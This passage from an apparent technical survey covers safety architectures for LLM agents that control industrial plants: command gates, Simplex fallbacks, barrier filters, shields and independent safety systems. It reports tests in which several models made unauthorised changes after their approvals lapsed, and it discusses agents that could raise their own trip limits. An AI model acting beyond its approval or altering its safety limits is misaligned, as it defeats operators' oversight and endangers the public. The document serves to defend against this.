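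The digital twin calculates the power on each line with a simplified set of linear equations (a DC power flow). In the safe set S, the network stays in one piece, every line and generator stays within its limits, and cuts in supply stay within a total limit and a stricter one for critical customers. If x is the grid's current state, a the proposed action and f̂(x, a) the twin's predicted state, the release rule is

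G(x, a) = 1 if a fits the schema and f̂(x, a) is in S; otherwise G(x, a) = 0

The gate releases the command only if G is 1. Otherwise it changes nothing, lists the limits the command would break, and refers the problem to an operator or a separately certified controller.

Rafy proves that no released command takes the grid outside S, under three assumptions: every request to the equipment passes through the gate, the equipment carries out only released commands, and the twin exactly predicts every quantity that S limits. Access control can ensure the first two, although a PLC that accepts unauthenticated Modbus messages violates both. The proof relies most heavily on the third, which no real plant fully satisfies.

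Rafy tested the gate on the IEEE 14-bus system, a standard test grid with 14 junctions (buses), five generators and 20 lines. A program that chose actions at random, not an LLM, produced the proposals. In 500 trials simulating an agent under attack, the program was set to choose an unsafe action 84% of the time and did so 421 times. Schema checking alone let all 421 through, because every command was well formed. A filter that looked for suspicious text let through 210. The gate let through none, and blocked no safe action in the 500 trials without an attack.

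The zero shows only that the software follows its own rule, because Rafy labelled each action safe or unsafe with the same model, grid state and limits that the gate used. The 84% is a setting of the experiment, so it does not measure how often attackers succeed against an LLM.

A separate test of 1,000 proposals is more informative because the gate's data differed from the simulated grid. In one version, the load at each bus was randomly higher or lower than the gate's figure. In the other, every line could carry less power than the gate assumed. The table shows the share of unsafe actions that the gate accepted.

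| Size of error | Wrong loads | Overestimated line ratings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| 5% | 1.94% | 10.24% |
| 10% | 4.02% | 16.85% |
| 20% | 5.63% | 30.09% |

Errors in the loads partly cancel out, but the errors in the ratings all make the gate too lenient. The gate blocked no safe actions in either version, but with overestimated ratings it could not have blocked any, because an action that stays within the true ratings also stays within the higher ones.

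In the main experiment, the generator picked its unsafe actions from the eight most severe in each scenario. An LLM that makes plausible mistakes might more often propose actions only slightly over a limit, and a slightly inaccurate twin is more likely to approve those actions.

### A wrong flow reading in the dosing plant

Suppose there is no step limit and the agent asks to raise the dose from 2 to 3 mg/L. The flow meter reads 1,000 m³/h, so the gate's twin predicts an outlet concentration of 3 mg/L and the gate releases the command. The PLC then raises the pump to 3 kg/h. But if the true flow is only 600 m³/h, the real dose is 5 mg/L. The twin's prediction is wrong because it relies on the same faulty meter reading as the PLC.

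If the meter has been wrong for some hours, the old setpoint has already brought the outlet to 3.33 mg/L. At the lower flow, water spends 50 minutes in the tank on average, and the outlet rises above 4 mg/L about 26 minutes after the write.

One remedy is a margin. If the true flow could be lower than the reading by a fraction e, the gate should accept a setpoint s only when

s / (1 − e) ≤ 4 mg/L

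The highest acceptable setpoint is 3.6 mg/L for a possible error of 10% and 2.4 mg/L for 40%. The lower limit leaves little room to add chlorine when more is really needed. Rafy notes that such margins reduce wrong releases but cause more unnecessary refusals, and calls the balance a decision about operating policy.

Redundant sensors let the plant use a smaller margin, because they can reveal large errors. A second flow meter would show the discrepancy at once. The outlet analyser would also reveal a long-standing error, since it would read 3.33 mg/L when the twin predicted 2 mg/L. But if the meter had frozen just ten minutes earlier, as the flow dropped, the outlet reading would have risen only to 2.24 mg/L, which could be mistaken for normal variation. Scales under the chlorine container would not reveal the error, because the container loses 2 kg per hour whatever the water flow.

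The gate must also account for when each sensor is reliable. The relative-humidity sensors in Joo and Kim's plant become unreliable below about 5%, where the plant mostly operates, so its operating rules give priority to the dew-point sensors.

When readings are old or disagree, the gate should refuse commands that raise the dose. It should not refuse every command, because the current setpoint may be the problem. When the meter reads 1,000 m³/h, a setpoint of 2 mg/L means the outlet eventually settles within its limits for any true flow from 500 to 2,000 m³/h. The gate can therefore always allow a return to 2 mg/L, even when the flow reading may be wrong.

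The release rule can block a command that would correct an unsafe state. Suppose the outlet has reached 4.8 mg/L and the agent asks to return the dose to 2. Five minutes later the outlet would still be at an unsafe 4.37 mg/L, so a gate that checks the predicted state at that moment would block the correction. Once the plant is outside the safe set, the gate needs another rule, such as releasing any command that brings the plant back sooner than doing nothing would.

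### Changes between approval and execution

A correct approval can be out of date by the time the command takes effect. The gate might approve a chlorine dose of 3 mg/L just before staff connect a container of solution 1.5 times as strong as the last one. The command would then produce a dose of 4.5 mg/L.

Software engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) built 66 tasks to study it in LLM agents. They combined three defences, which were rewriting prompts, monitoring whether the checked state had changed, and fusing tools, but reduced the rate of such vulnerabilities in the agents' executed actions only from 12% to 8%.

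A stricter approach is to check authority again at the moment of the change. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, calls this commit-time authorisation. It requires five things to hold when the change takes effect:

| Requirement | Example for a write of 2.8 mg/L |
|---|---|
| The approval is still live | The supervisor has not withdrawn it |
| The facts behind it are current | The same chlorine solution is in use |
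| Any earlier steps are complete | The laboratory has finished the strength test |
| The command matches the approval exactly | The value is 2.8 and the target is the chlorine setpoint |
| The route is still allowed | Nobody has cancelled the agent's session |

All five items must belong to the same approval. Suppose the supervisor approves 2.8 mg/L, and staff then change the chlorine container. The supervisor approves 2.8 mg/L for the new solution but withdraws this second approval after a strength test. If nobody withdraws the original approval, software that checks each item separately could combine that approval with the current solution record and release a write that no valid approval covers.

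The check and the change must also happen as one indivisible step. Santos-Grueiro tested this on three small software services by withdrawing authority just after a successful check. In all three, an ordinary recheck before the write let the change through, while a check inside the write operation refused it. The check inside the write operation also allowed every authorised change in the same set of tests.

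Agents did not reliably notice such changes themselves. In a larger test, five models had instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held. When something changed without notice, four of the models completed unauthorised changes in 25 to 34 of 36 runs each. The fifth, Claude Fable 5, did so in 17 of the 22 runs that its provider did not refuse. Timely notices nearly eliminated unauthorised changes for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but a notice cannot help if something changes after the agent has sent its command.

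An agent can also invalidate an approval by its own actions. In another test, all five models bundled two writes that had been approved for the same version of a record. The first write changed the record, so the approval no longer covered the second, yet an unprotected system applied both. The same problem would arise in the dosing plant if commands specified increments. With the dose at 2 mg/L, two separate requests to add 1.5 mg/L would each pass, because each would raise the dose to 3.5 mg/L, but together they would raise it to 5 mg/L. Typed commands should therefore give the new setpoint, not the change.

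If one system holds the approvals and another applies the changes, the approval system can issue a reservation that covers one exact command, works once and soon expires. A supervisor who then withdraws the approval may be unable to stop the write until the reservation expires. A shorter lifetime reduces this risk but can block valid writes. In one desktop test with 16 workers, almost no writes succeeded with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, but all succeeded with a lifetime of 10 seconds when the workers changed separate records.

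All these tests used software services. Unlike a database record, the water flow in a plant can't be locked during a write. The nearest equivalent to a lock in the dosing plant would be a final check in the PLC's own program, in the same scan that adopts the new setpoint, although the flow may still change a second later. A PLC that cannot verify approvals could at least check the plant mode, the current setpoint and the age of the command.

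### Sending failed plans back to the model

A refusal can be useful to an agent if it includes the reason. Two studies from Imperial College London, the later one with Helmut Schmidt University, use this idea to improve LLM plans. An LLM proposes a plan, a simulation runs it, and a validator checks the result. If the plan fails, the software returns the reasons to the LLM and asks for another plan. After a fixed number of failed attempts, a fallback or a person takes over.

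The right check depends on the kind of plan. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes changes of operating mode, where each step must be an allowed transition, from changes of setpoint, where the plant's continuous response matters. Both studies cover one problem of each kind.

In *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, Vyas and Mercangöz (2025) first gave models random diagrams of 4 to 25 operating states and asked for a route from a fault to normal operation. With up to five retries, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini found a valid route every time. A small Llama model succeeded on only 30% of the largest diagrams, often repeating a route that the validator had already rejected. An ordinary search algorithm would also find a route every time, so this result is better evidence for the retry loop than for using an LLM to plan routes.

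Vyas and Mercangöz then had LLMs control two small laboratory heaters, one of them constantly cooled by a fan. They describe the result as similar to PID control, but GPT-3.5's average error was about 35% larger than PID's on the real heaters and about three times as large on a digital twin.

The real heaters also kept warming under the old command while the LLM generated a new one, so fresh readings conflicted with its predictions and led to more retries. A decision took 34 seconds on average, compared with 12 seconds on the twin, and the slowest took 73 seconds.

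The LLM also predicted temperature poorly. Its forecast 30 seconds ahead was 3.3 K above the solution of the heaters' equations, partly because it sometimes left out heat losses. Newer models may do better, but a short conventional program can solve these equations reliably, so a gate doesn't need an LLM for the prediction.

The 2026 study *From Detection to Action* uses ordinary code for the simulation and most of the checking. The validator rejects plans that break interlocks or operating limits, take too long to recover, or move equipment too fast. The tests used simulations of a four-tank mixing unit and a chemical reactor.

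| Process | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing unit | 60 of 60 runs succeeded | 51 of 60 |
| Reactor | 28 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Average time per run | 33 s mixing, 52 s reactor | 41 s mixing, 43 s reactor |

The five faults listed for the mixing unit account for 50 of the 60 runs, so the other ten may have had no fault. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 41 of the 50 runs with a listed fault.

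In one reactor fault, deposits gradually reduced the cooling until the cooling valve could no longer compensate. The accepted plan reduced the inflow so that the reaction produced less heat. With the cooling valve stuck nearly closed, GPT-4.1-mini needed about two retries per run and always found an acceptable plan. GPT-4o-mini succeeded in four of ten runs, and retries did not help in the other six. Reactor runs that ended in the fallback count as failures even if the plant kept operating. A low score therefore means that the model often failed to find a plan the validator would accept, not necessarily that the plant was unsafe.

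Whether a minute is acceptable depends on how the plant detects the problem. In the dosing plant, there is time for one of these runs after a pump-rate alarm, but not after an outlet-concentration alarm.

The simulations were also favourable to the agents. The twin can test a plan only against faults that engineers have modelled, and the study calls for checks that allow for model error and sensor noise. In OperAItor, the later simulated plant by Vyas and Mercangöz, the twin matched the plant exactly and simulated time stopped while the LLM decided.

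Retries add risk when the validator is imperfect. If it accepts 5.63% of unsafe plans, as Rafy's gate did with 20% load errors, and a model submits five unsafe plans, the chance that at least one passes is about 25%, assuming independent errors. A model that learns from each refusal might raise that chance by finding the kinds of unsafe plans the validator misses. The system should therefore alert an operator after repeated refusals.

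### What a check on one command misses

A gate runs only when it receives a command, so it cannot detect a failure to send one. Suppose an agent has permission to stop dosing for maintenance, and the gate predicts 15 minutes ahead. It predicts that the outlet concentration will fall from 2 to 1.21 mg/L, so it allows the stop. If the agent never restarts the pump, the concentration drops below 1 mg/L after 21 minutes without another command to check. The gate could look further ahead, but then it would refuse a harmless ten-minute stop. A better solution is for the stop command to expire after 15 minutes, so that the PLC returns to 2 mg/L by itself.

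The same short prediction would miss a slow overdose. A dose of 5 mg/L brings the outlet to only 3.18 mg/L after 15 minutes but takes it over the limit after 33 minutes. For lasting changes, the gate has to predict the concentration at which the tank will settle. Rafy's grid calculation avoids this problem by working out the new steady flows directly, but it does not cover what happens before the grid reaches them.

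Checking one command at a time can also let an agent use up the plant's reserves. Disconnecting a grid line may be safe as long as the remaining lines work, but a single failure could then overload another line or cut off customers. Rafy did not test such failures, or attacks that spread harm over several commands. Alhazmi's software approved each of the actions that led to a shutdown.

Cumulative limits like those on Joo and Kim's plant can help. In the dosing plant, a limit of 0.2 mg/L per step only delays an overdose when the chlorine solution is 1.5 times the strength configured in the PLC. If the agent could add no more than 0.4 mg/L to the normal setpoint before an operator reviewed the change, the real dose would rise no higher than 3.6 mg/L, even if the twin did not account for the stronger solution.

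The prediction also assumes that the equipment will carry out the command. OperAItor keeps separate records of what the ordinary controller requests, what the agent requests, what the protective system allows and what the equipment delivers. A valve stuck at 20% won't open fully, even if the command is valid. The dosing gate should therefore read the pump rate after each write, and check later that the outlet reading is changing as predicted. If it isn't, the gate should stop releasing increases until someone finds out why.

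The plant keeps changing between these checks. A robot arm moves so quickly that its permission has to be tied to its motion, and a process with a fast controller needs a safety filter that continuously corrects the controller's output.

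## Safety filters and fallback controllers

A command gate either releases a proposed setpoint or refuses it. That suits an agent that writes setpoints occasionally, but a learned controller that adjusts the pump every minute needs a component that always supplies a usable dose. A safety filter does this by changing or overriding the controller's output so that the plant stays in the safe set. Engineers don't have to prove that the learned controller behaves correctly in every situation, because a simpler component that they have verified determines the final command.

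For this section, suppose that the dosing plant occasionally needs high doses, so the PLC accepts any dose up to the pump's limit of 20 mg/L. The agent chooses a new dose every minute, and the concentration at the outlet must stay between 1 and 4 mg/L.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture began as a way to upgrade industrial software safely. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a factory whose line manager refused to install a process improvement that had worked on a pilot plant, because the last change to the PLC code had brought the process down. Their solution was to run new software alongside a trusted controller that takes over if the new software malfunctions. They demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, a pole that falls over without constant correction, and invited the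 audience to insert bugs into the control software. They report that the bugs could not degrade control of the pendulum.

*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes an architecture with three parts: a high-performance controller with no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that decides which of the two drives the plant. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*. The aircraft's sophisticated normal controller should keep it within the conditions that a second controller can handle. The second controller uses control laws developed for the older 747.

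The monitor has to switch while the fallback controller can still recover. In the dosing plant, the fallback is a constant dose of 2 mg/L, and the monitor checks the outlet once a minute. At worst, the agent doses 20 mg/L until the next check, and the outlet concentration goes from c to

c(1) = 20 − (20 − c) · e^(−1/30)

For c(1) to be at most 4, 20 − c must be at least 16 · e^(1/30), which is 16.54, so the fallback must take over once the outlet concentration reaches about 3.46 mg/L. The fallback dose immediately lowers any outlet concentration above 2 mg/L, so the outlet stays within the limit.

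The same calculation for a dose of zero gives a lower threshold of 1.03 mg/L. This is much closer to its limit than the upper threshold is, because a zero dose is only 1 mg/L below the lower limit, whereas a dose of 20 mg/L is 16 mg/L above the upper limit.

The monitor needs a separate threshold for returning control to the agent. If the agent kept requesting 20 mg/L and regained control whenever the outlet concentration fell below 3.46 mg/L, it would get another minute at full dose roughly every ten minutes, and the outlet concentration would swing between about 3.4 and 4 mg/L. If the monitor waited until the concentration fell below 2.5 mg/L, the agent would be without control for about 40 minutes each time, which gives operators a chance to find out what is wrong.

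### A fallback that nobody has verified

A constant dose is easy to verify, but some plants need a more complicated fallback. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to use a fallback controller that may be wrong. At each step, the fallback controller proposes a sequence of commands that begins with the agent's command and then brings the system to safety. A decision module checks the whole sequence against a model of the system. It accepts the sequence only if the system would stay safe throughout and could then safely repeat the last command forever. Otherwise, it continues with the last sequence it accepted.

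Suppose the outlet concentration is 3.2 mg/L and the agent requests a dose of 12 mg/L. The module checks a sequence of 12 mg/L for one minute, then 2 mg/L indefinitely. It accepts the sequence because the outlet concentration would rise to 3.49 mg/L and then fall. If the agent next requests 20 mg/L, the concentration would reach 4.03 mg/L, so the module rejects that sequence and continues with the stored dose of 2 mg/L. It would still accept a request for 5 mg/L, although under the fixed threshold of 3.46 mg/L the agent would already have lost control.

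Mehmood and colleagues prove that the system stays safe whatever either controller outputs, provided it starts with a safe sequence and the decision module never accepts an unsafe one. If a controller crashes or a check takes too long, the stored sequence keeps running.

In a simulation of three F-16 aircraft flying towards one another, the original collision-avoidance software let two of them come within 175 feet. Black-Box Simplex kept them at least 1,602 feet apart, against a required 1,500. With 15 aircraft, the smallest separation was 1,500.5 feet, which meets the requirement in simulation but leaves almost no room for error in the model of the aircraft. In a separate test with simulated robots, the module could allow for sensor noise and disturbances in about 2 milliseconds.

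### Control barrier functions

Simplex replaces the agent's command completely. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a filter based on a control barrier function instead changes the command as little as necessary.

The method starts with a function h of the plant's state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The filter requires

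dh/dt ≥ −α · h

where α is a positive constant. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly. As h approaches zero, its permitted rate of fall also approaches zero, so a plant that starts inside the safe set stays there. *Using Finite-Time Control to Synthesize Dynamic Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) calls h a control barrier function only if, at every state in the safe set, the actuators can deliver some command that meets such a condition. The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the requested one.

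For the upper chlorine limit, h = 4 − c. With a dose u, the outlet changes at a rate of (u − c)/τ, so h changes at −(u − c)/τ. The condition becomes

u ≤ c + ατ(4 − c)

With the outlet at 2 mg/L, τ = 0.5 hours and α = 1 per hour, the highest permitted dose is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3 mg/L. The filter cuts a request for 20 mg/L to 3 mg/L and leaves a request for 2.5 mg/L unchanged. A second function, c − 1, protects the lower limit and gives a minimum dose of 1.5 mg/L at the same outlet concentration.

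A higher α makes the filter intervene later. At 10 per hour, it would allow a dose of 12 mg/L when the outlet is at its normal level. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a version for controllers that act at intervals, in which the distance to the limit may shrink by at most a fixed fraction at each step. With a fraction of 1 and a one-minute step, the dosing filter allows a requested dose of 20 mg/L until the outlet reaches 3.46 mg/L. Simplex takes over at the same level, but the filter reduces the dose gradually from there.

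The filter enforces only the limits. If the agent requests 20 mg/L all day and α is 1 per hour, the outlet rises to 3.26 mg/L after one hour and 3.90 mg/L after three, then stays just below 4 mg/L. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses related problems, in which a filtered system settles at an undesired point or cycles endlessly.

The filter also recovers slowly once the plant is outside the safe set. With the outlet at 4.8 mg/L, it permits a dose of up to 4.4 mg/L, and the outlet then falls slowly towards 4 mg/L without ever reaching it. The fallback dose of 2 mg/L would bring the outlet below 4 mg/L in about ten minutes. A plant with a barrier filter therefore still needs a fallback controller.

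Finding a valid barrier function h is the main practical obstacle. This is easy for a single well-mixed tank, but *Reachability Barrier Networks* (2025) notes that engineers often design h by hand for a specific system, and that approximations of h may lack formal guarantees, particularly when actuators have limited range.

### Shields for reinforcement learning

A shield handles rules about sequences and timing, which are awkward to express as a single function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre hot-water tank. The inlet valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second when open, and users draw up to 1 litre per second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

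Engineers write these rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about time. An algorithm combines the rules with a simplified model of the tank to form a game in which the controller chooses the valve setting and an opponent chooses the flows, within the model's ranges. The algorithm finds every state from which the controller can avoid breaking a rule, whatever the opponent does. The shield allows only actions that lead to those states.

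For the hot-water tank, the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second adds 6 litres, which could fill the tank if nobody draws any water. A filter that checked only one second ahead would allow the valve to open at 95 litres and then have no permitted action that could prevent an overflow.

The dosing plant could use a similar rule. If the chlorine pump had to stay off for ten minutes after each stop, the shield would block stop commands when the chlorine concentration at the outlet was below 1.4 mg/L, because it would fall below 1 mg/L before the pump could restart.

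A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or replace unsafe actions after the agent chooses them. The second method works even with a finished controller that was designed without a shield. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the shield must stay in place after training, because an agent penalised for unsafe choices may still make them.

If the plant behaves in a way that the model rules out, the algorithm counts the game as won. The shield then permits every action, even though the model is wrong. A plant should detect this condition and switch to its fallback controller.

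*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes shielding easier by generating the model automatically and computing the shield once, before training. But its test environments are small grid worlds whose rules already exist as software. For a chemical plant, engineers would have to build and check the model themselves.

### What the guarantees need

All these methods need a valid model of the plant, and they tolerate disturbances only up to a known size. For example, if the incoming water may already contain up to 0.5 mg/L of chlorine, the Simplex threshold drops from 3.46 to 3.44. If nobody knows the maximum, no threshold is safe. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) extends the theory of barrier functions to plants whose behaviour departs from the model.

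Simplex and barrier filters can respond very differently to the same fault. In the table, the outlet starts at 2 mg/L, the agent always requests 20, and the filter uses α = 1 per hour.

| Fault | Simplex | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| Chlorine solution is 1.5 times the assumed strength | Outlet can reach 4.33 mg/L, then falls below 4 within 9 minutes | Outlet passes 4 mg/L after 27 minutes and heads for 12 |
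| Outlet analyser shows a tenth of the true value | Fallback never takes over, and outlet heads for 20 mg/L | Outlet settles at 2.1 mg/L |

With the stronger solution, Simplex recovers because its fallback has a wide margin. A setpoint of 2 mg/L delivers 3 mg/L, which is still safe. The barrier filter keeps permitting the highest dose that is safe according to its model, but the actual dose is 50% higher. Dividing the filter's upper limit by 1.5 would fix this, but the agent could then never exceed 2 mg/L from the normal outlet.

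With the faulty analyser, Simplex never switches to its fallback controller because the reading never reaches the switching threshold. The barrier filter does better only because its α is low. With α at 10 per hour, the outlet concentration would approach about 14 mg/L. A low α therefore also gives some protection against faulty sensors, but it restricts the agent when everything works.

Safety filters and fallback controllers work only if the actuators can carry out their corrections. If the chlorine line is 90% blocked, the chlorine concentration at the outlet falls below 1 mg/L in 24 minutes, even at the fallback setpoint. If the pump sticks at full speed, neither a filter nor a fallback controller can slow it down.

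The fallback must also keep working when the agent fails. Sha requires that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the simple component, that this component runs on time, and that it functions correctly despite every fault the design is meant to tolerate. In the dosing plant, this means running the monitor and the fallback in PLC logic that the agent cannot change. Sha and colleagues also require all the new software's external communication to go through the safety component, so that the software cannot bypass it.

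### Delays, connected units and lost connections

The monitor must switch earlier when its reading is old. The table gives the Simplex threshold for different delays between measuring the outlet and the fallback taking effect. Each delay includes the wait for the next check.

| Total delay | Outlet at which the fallback must take over |
|---|---|
| 1 second | 3.99 mg/L |
| 1 minute | 3.46 mg/L |
| 2 minutes | 2.90 mg/L |
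| 3 minutes | 2.32 mg/L |
| 4 minutes | 1.72 mg/L |

With a four-minute delay, the agent could not take control even at the normal outlet concentration of 2 mg/L. The monitor can reduce this problem by checking more often and using the PLC's record of recent doses to estimate the current concentration. The agent's response time doesn't affect these thresholds, as long as the monitor runs without waiting for the agent.

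When a long chain of equipment separates the actuator from the sensor, the monitor may react too late. Suppose the water flows through a second, identical tank, and the monitor measures only the second outlet. When that outlet reads 3.9 mg/L, the first tank may already be at 8 mg/L. Even if the pump stops immediately, the concentration at the second outlet rises to about 4.8 mg/L. A limit of 4 mg/L on the first tank prevents this. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) extends the method to limits on quantities that the actuator affects only indirectly, such as the concentration at the second outlet.

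When several units have their own controllers, each fallback depends on what its neighbours do. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) handles this with contracts, in which each component guarantees certain behaviour as long as its stated assumptions hold. For example, the dosing plant could guarantee at most 3 mg/L at its outlet and a booster station downstream could guarantee to add at most 1 mg/L, so the total would stay within 4 mg/L. But the dosing plant's fallback would then have to take over at 2.42 mg/L instead of 3.46 mg/L, which would give the agent much less freedom.

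If the agent runs on a cloud-hosted model, the plant must also handle lost connections, when the last setpoint stays in force. If that setpoint was 5 mg/L, the outlet reaches the 3.46 threshold after about 20 minutes, and the fallback takes over. The fallback works only if the monitor runs at the plant. A timer in the PLC would also help by returning the dose to 2 mg/L if no valid message arrives for, say, ten minutes.

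When the agent reconnects, it may act on data from before the interruption. Sha and colleagues' procedure for installing new software also suits reconnection. The new software receives current data and calculates its outputs, but the plant doesn't use them until they have settled. The PLC should also discard any commands that queued up while the connection was down.

Du and Chan describe a compromise that keeps heavy reasoning in the cloud and runs time-critical functions, or a smaller language model, on local hardware. A local model does not depend on an outside network, but its commands still need a safety filter.

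### Which LLM designs have guarantees

In their September 2026 survey, Du and Chan rank designs by the guarantees they preserve. Offline programming ranks highest, followed by designs in which an LLM supervises a conventional controller, whose own control loop can remain stable. When the LLM plans or issues the actions directly, the guarantees are weak and the evidence is mostly empirical. For designs in which LLMs coordinate groups of machines, Du and Chan find real safety guarantees only where a certified filter checks what the LLM proposes.

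Du and Chan found no design with an LLM in the running control loop that had a formal guarantee covering the complete system. Filters, fallbacks and statistical bounds on errors exist separately, and Du and Chan consider combining them the central open problem. Their template for a stability proof assumes a known bound on how often and how badly the LLM errs, and no current method reliably provides one. They do not claim to have covered all the literature, so they may have missed an exception.

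Stability also does not guarantee safety, since the dosing plant's PLC could steadily hold an unsafe setpoint of 20 mg/L. Simplex and barrier filters do not need a bound on the LLM's errors, because their proofs cover any command it might issue. But they guarantee only the limits that engineers have written down, and only while the conditions above hold.

The agent must also be unable to change the limits. Some supervisory designs that Du and Chan describe let the LLM choose constraints as well as targets. An agent that could change the 4 mg/L limit, the value of α or the fallback dose could disable the protection without direct access to the pump.

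Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, also favour restricting the model's authority rather than trying to verify the model. They recommend Simplex as the last layer of protection while the system runs. They present this as a research agenda, not a tested system, and their main examples are vehicles and drones.

Aviation already relies on the same principle, and Google's cooling system used a similar one, switching to a neutral state when it violated a constraint. For a process plant, obtaining a sufficiently reliable model and sensors is probably harder than working out the filter's mathematics. In the dosing plant, the monitor, the filter and the fallback all run in one PLC and read the same analyser. A single fault in the PLC or the analyser could disable all three, so the plant also needs protection that depends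 on neither.

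## Independent safety systems and the arithmetic of risk

Process plants put several protections between a mistake and an accident, and at least one of them shares no equipment with the ordinary controls. If the protections are independent, engineers can multiply their failure probabilities to estimate how often a mistake will get past all of them.

### Layers around the process

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the main standards for these protections. IEC 61508 covers electronic safety systems in general, and IEC 61511 adapts it to process plants. The first edition of IEC 61511 (IEC, 2003) groups the protections into layers, with ordinary control closest to the process and the community's emergency response furthest out. The table compares a hypothetical chemical reactor with the dosing plant.

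| Layer | Chemical reactor | Dosing plant |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary control | Temperature controller | PLC, agent and command gate |
| Alarm and operator | Operator cuts the feed after an alarm | Operator cuts the dose after an alarm |
| SIS | Closes the feed valve | Closes the chlorine valve |
| Relief device | Relief valve or rupture disc | None |
| Emergency response | Evacuation | Stop the supply and warn customers |

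A relief valve has a spring that holds it shut until the pressure is high enough to push it open, and a rupture disc is a thin plate that bursts at a set pressure. Neither needs software, so an agent can't switch them off. But they respond only to pressure, so they wouldn't prevent an overdose of chlorine, which doesn't change the pressure.

An operator counts as a layer only if there is enough time to act. *Cyber LOPA* (2020), which extends this kind of analysis to cyberattacks, states this assumption and notes that some conservative analyses leave operators out. In the dosing plant, the outlet alarm leaves an operator 29 seconds to decide, so the calculation below gives no credit for the operator's response.

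### A trip with its own equipment

Suppose engineers add an SIS with a second analyser at the tank outlet, its own logic unit and its own shut-off valve on the chlorine line. The SIS trips, closing the valve, when the analyser reads 3.2 mg/L. If the dose jumps from 2 to 20 mg/L, the outlet reaches that concentration after 124 seconds. The reading arrives 60 seconds later and the valve takes 20 seconds to close, so the chlorine stops after 204 seconds, eight seconds before the outlet would otherwise pass 4 mg/L. A trip limit of 3.3 mg/L would stop the chlorine too late, and a limit of 3 mg/L might shut down dosing whenever the agent used its highest permitted setpoint.

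The safety instrumented system must be independent enough that a failure of ordinary control cannot compromise it. By default, IEC also requires it to hold the safe state until someone resets it and to have a manual control, such as a stop button, that works without the logic unit.

The agent should be able to read the status of the SIS. If the trip has closed the valve and the agent doesn't know, it will see the chlorine concentration falling and may keep raising the setpoint. When an operator resets the trip, the pump could deliver a dangerous dose. The agent also needs to know when staff have bypassed the trip, or disabled it for testing or repair.

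The agent must not be able to change the SIS's logic, bypasses or trip limits. Otherwise, an agent that wrongly decided on a dose of 20 mg/L could raise the trip limit to allow it. IEC requires keys or passwords on bypass switches and an operator interface that cannot change the SIS's program. It allows an ordinary control system to write to selected SIS variables, for example to choose trip limits for a particular product. But if a failure of that control system could stop the SIS from acting, the control system is itself safety-related. An agent with such access would therefore need the same scrutiny as the SIS.

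A data diode can carry the status to the agent. CISA recommends such one-way transfers and tells operators to add the AI system's failure states to their functional safety procedures.

### Triton

In 2017, attackers reached the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant, which MITRE's *Cyber Risk to Mission Case Study* (2022) places in Saudi Arabia. They used malware called Triton against the plant's safety instrumented system (SIS) in June and again in August, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The malware could have stopped the SIS from working or made it work unsafely. The US government attributes Triton to a Russian state research institute.

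The attackers had moved through the plant's office and control networks to the safety system. Bugs in their malware caused an anomaly that several safety controllers detected, and the plant shut down automatically. Investigators then found the malware. Without those bugs, the plant might have kept running with a compromised safety system, possibly without anyone noticing until the system was needed.

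The FBI recommends keeping safety systems on an isolated network, with engineering workstations that connect to no other network. It also recommends an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a safety controller's key switch is in the programming position. A writable connection between an AI agent and the SIS would undo much of this separation, because an attacker who took over the agent would have a route to the SIS.

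### Probability of failure on demand

A demand is an event that requires the SIS to act, and the probability of failure on demand (PFD) is the average probability that it fails to do so. Many dangerous faults, such as a stuck valve, stay hidden until someone tests the equipment. If such faults occur at a rate λ and the tests are a time T apart, a fault stays hidden for T/2 on average, which gives

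PFD ≈ λT / 2

*Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions* (Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee, 2025) uses illustrative rates of 1 dangerous fault per million hours for a sensor, 0.1 for a logic unit and 3 for a valve. If the dosing plant's trip has the same rates, it needs a test about every 4,900 hours, or just under seven months, for a PFD of 0.01. Nearly three quarters of the faults are in the valve, so a test that checks only the electronics would miss most of them.

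IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 divide safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs).

| SIL | PFD | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

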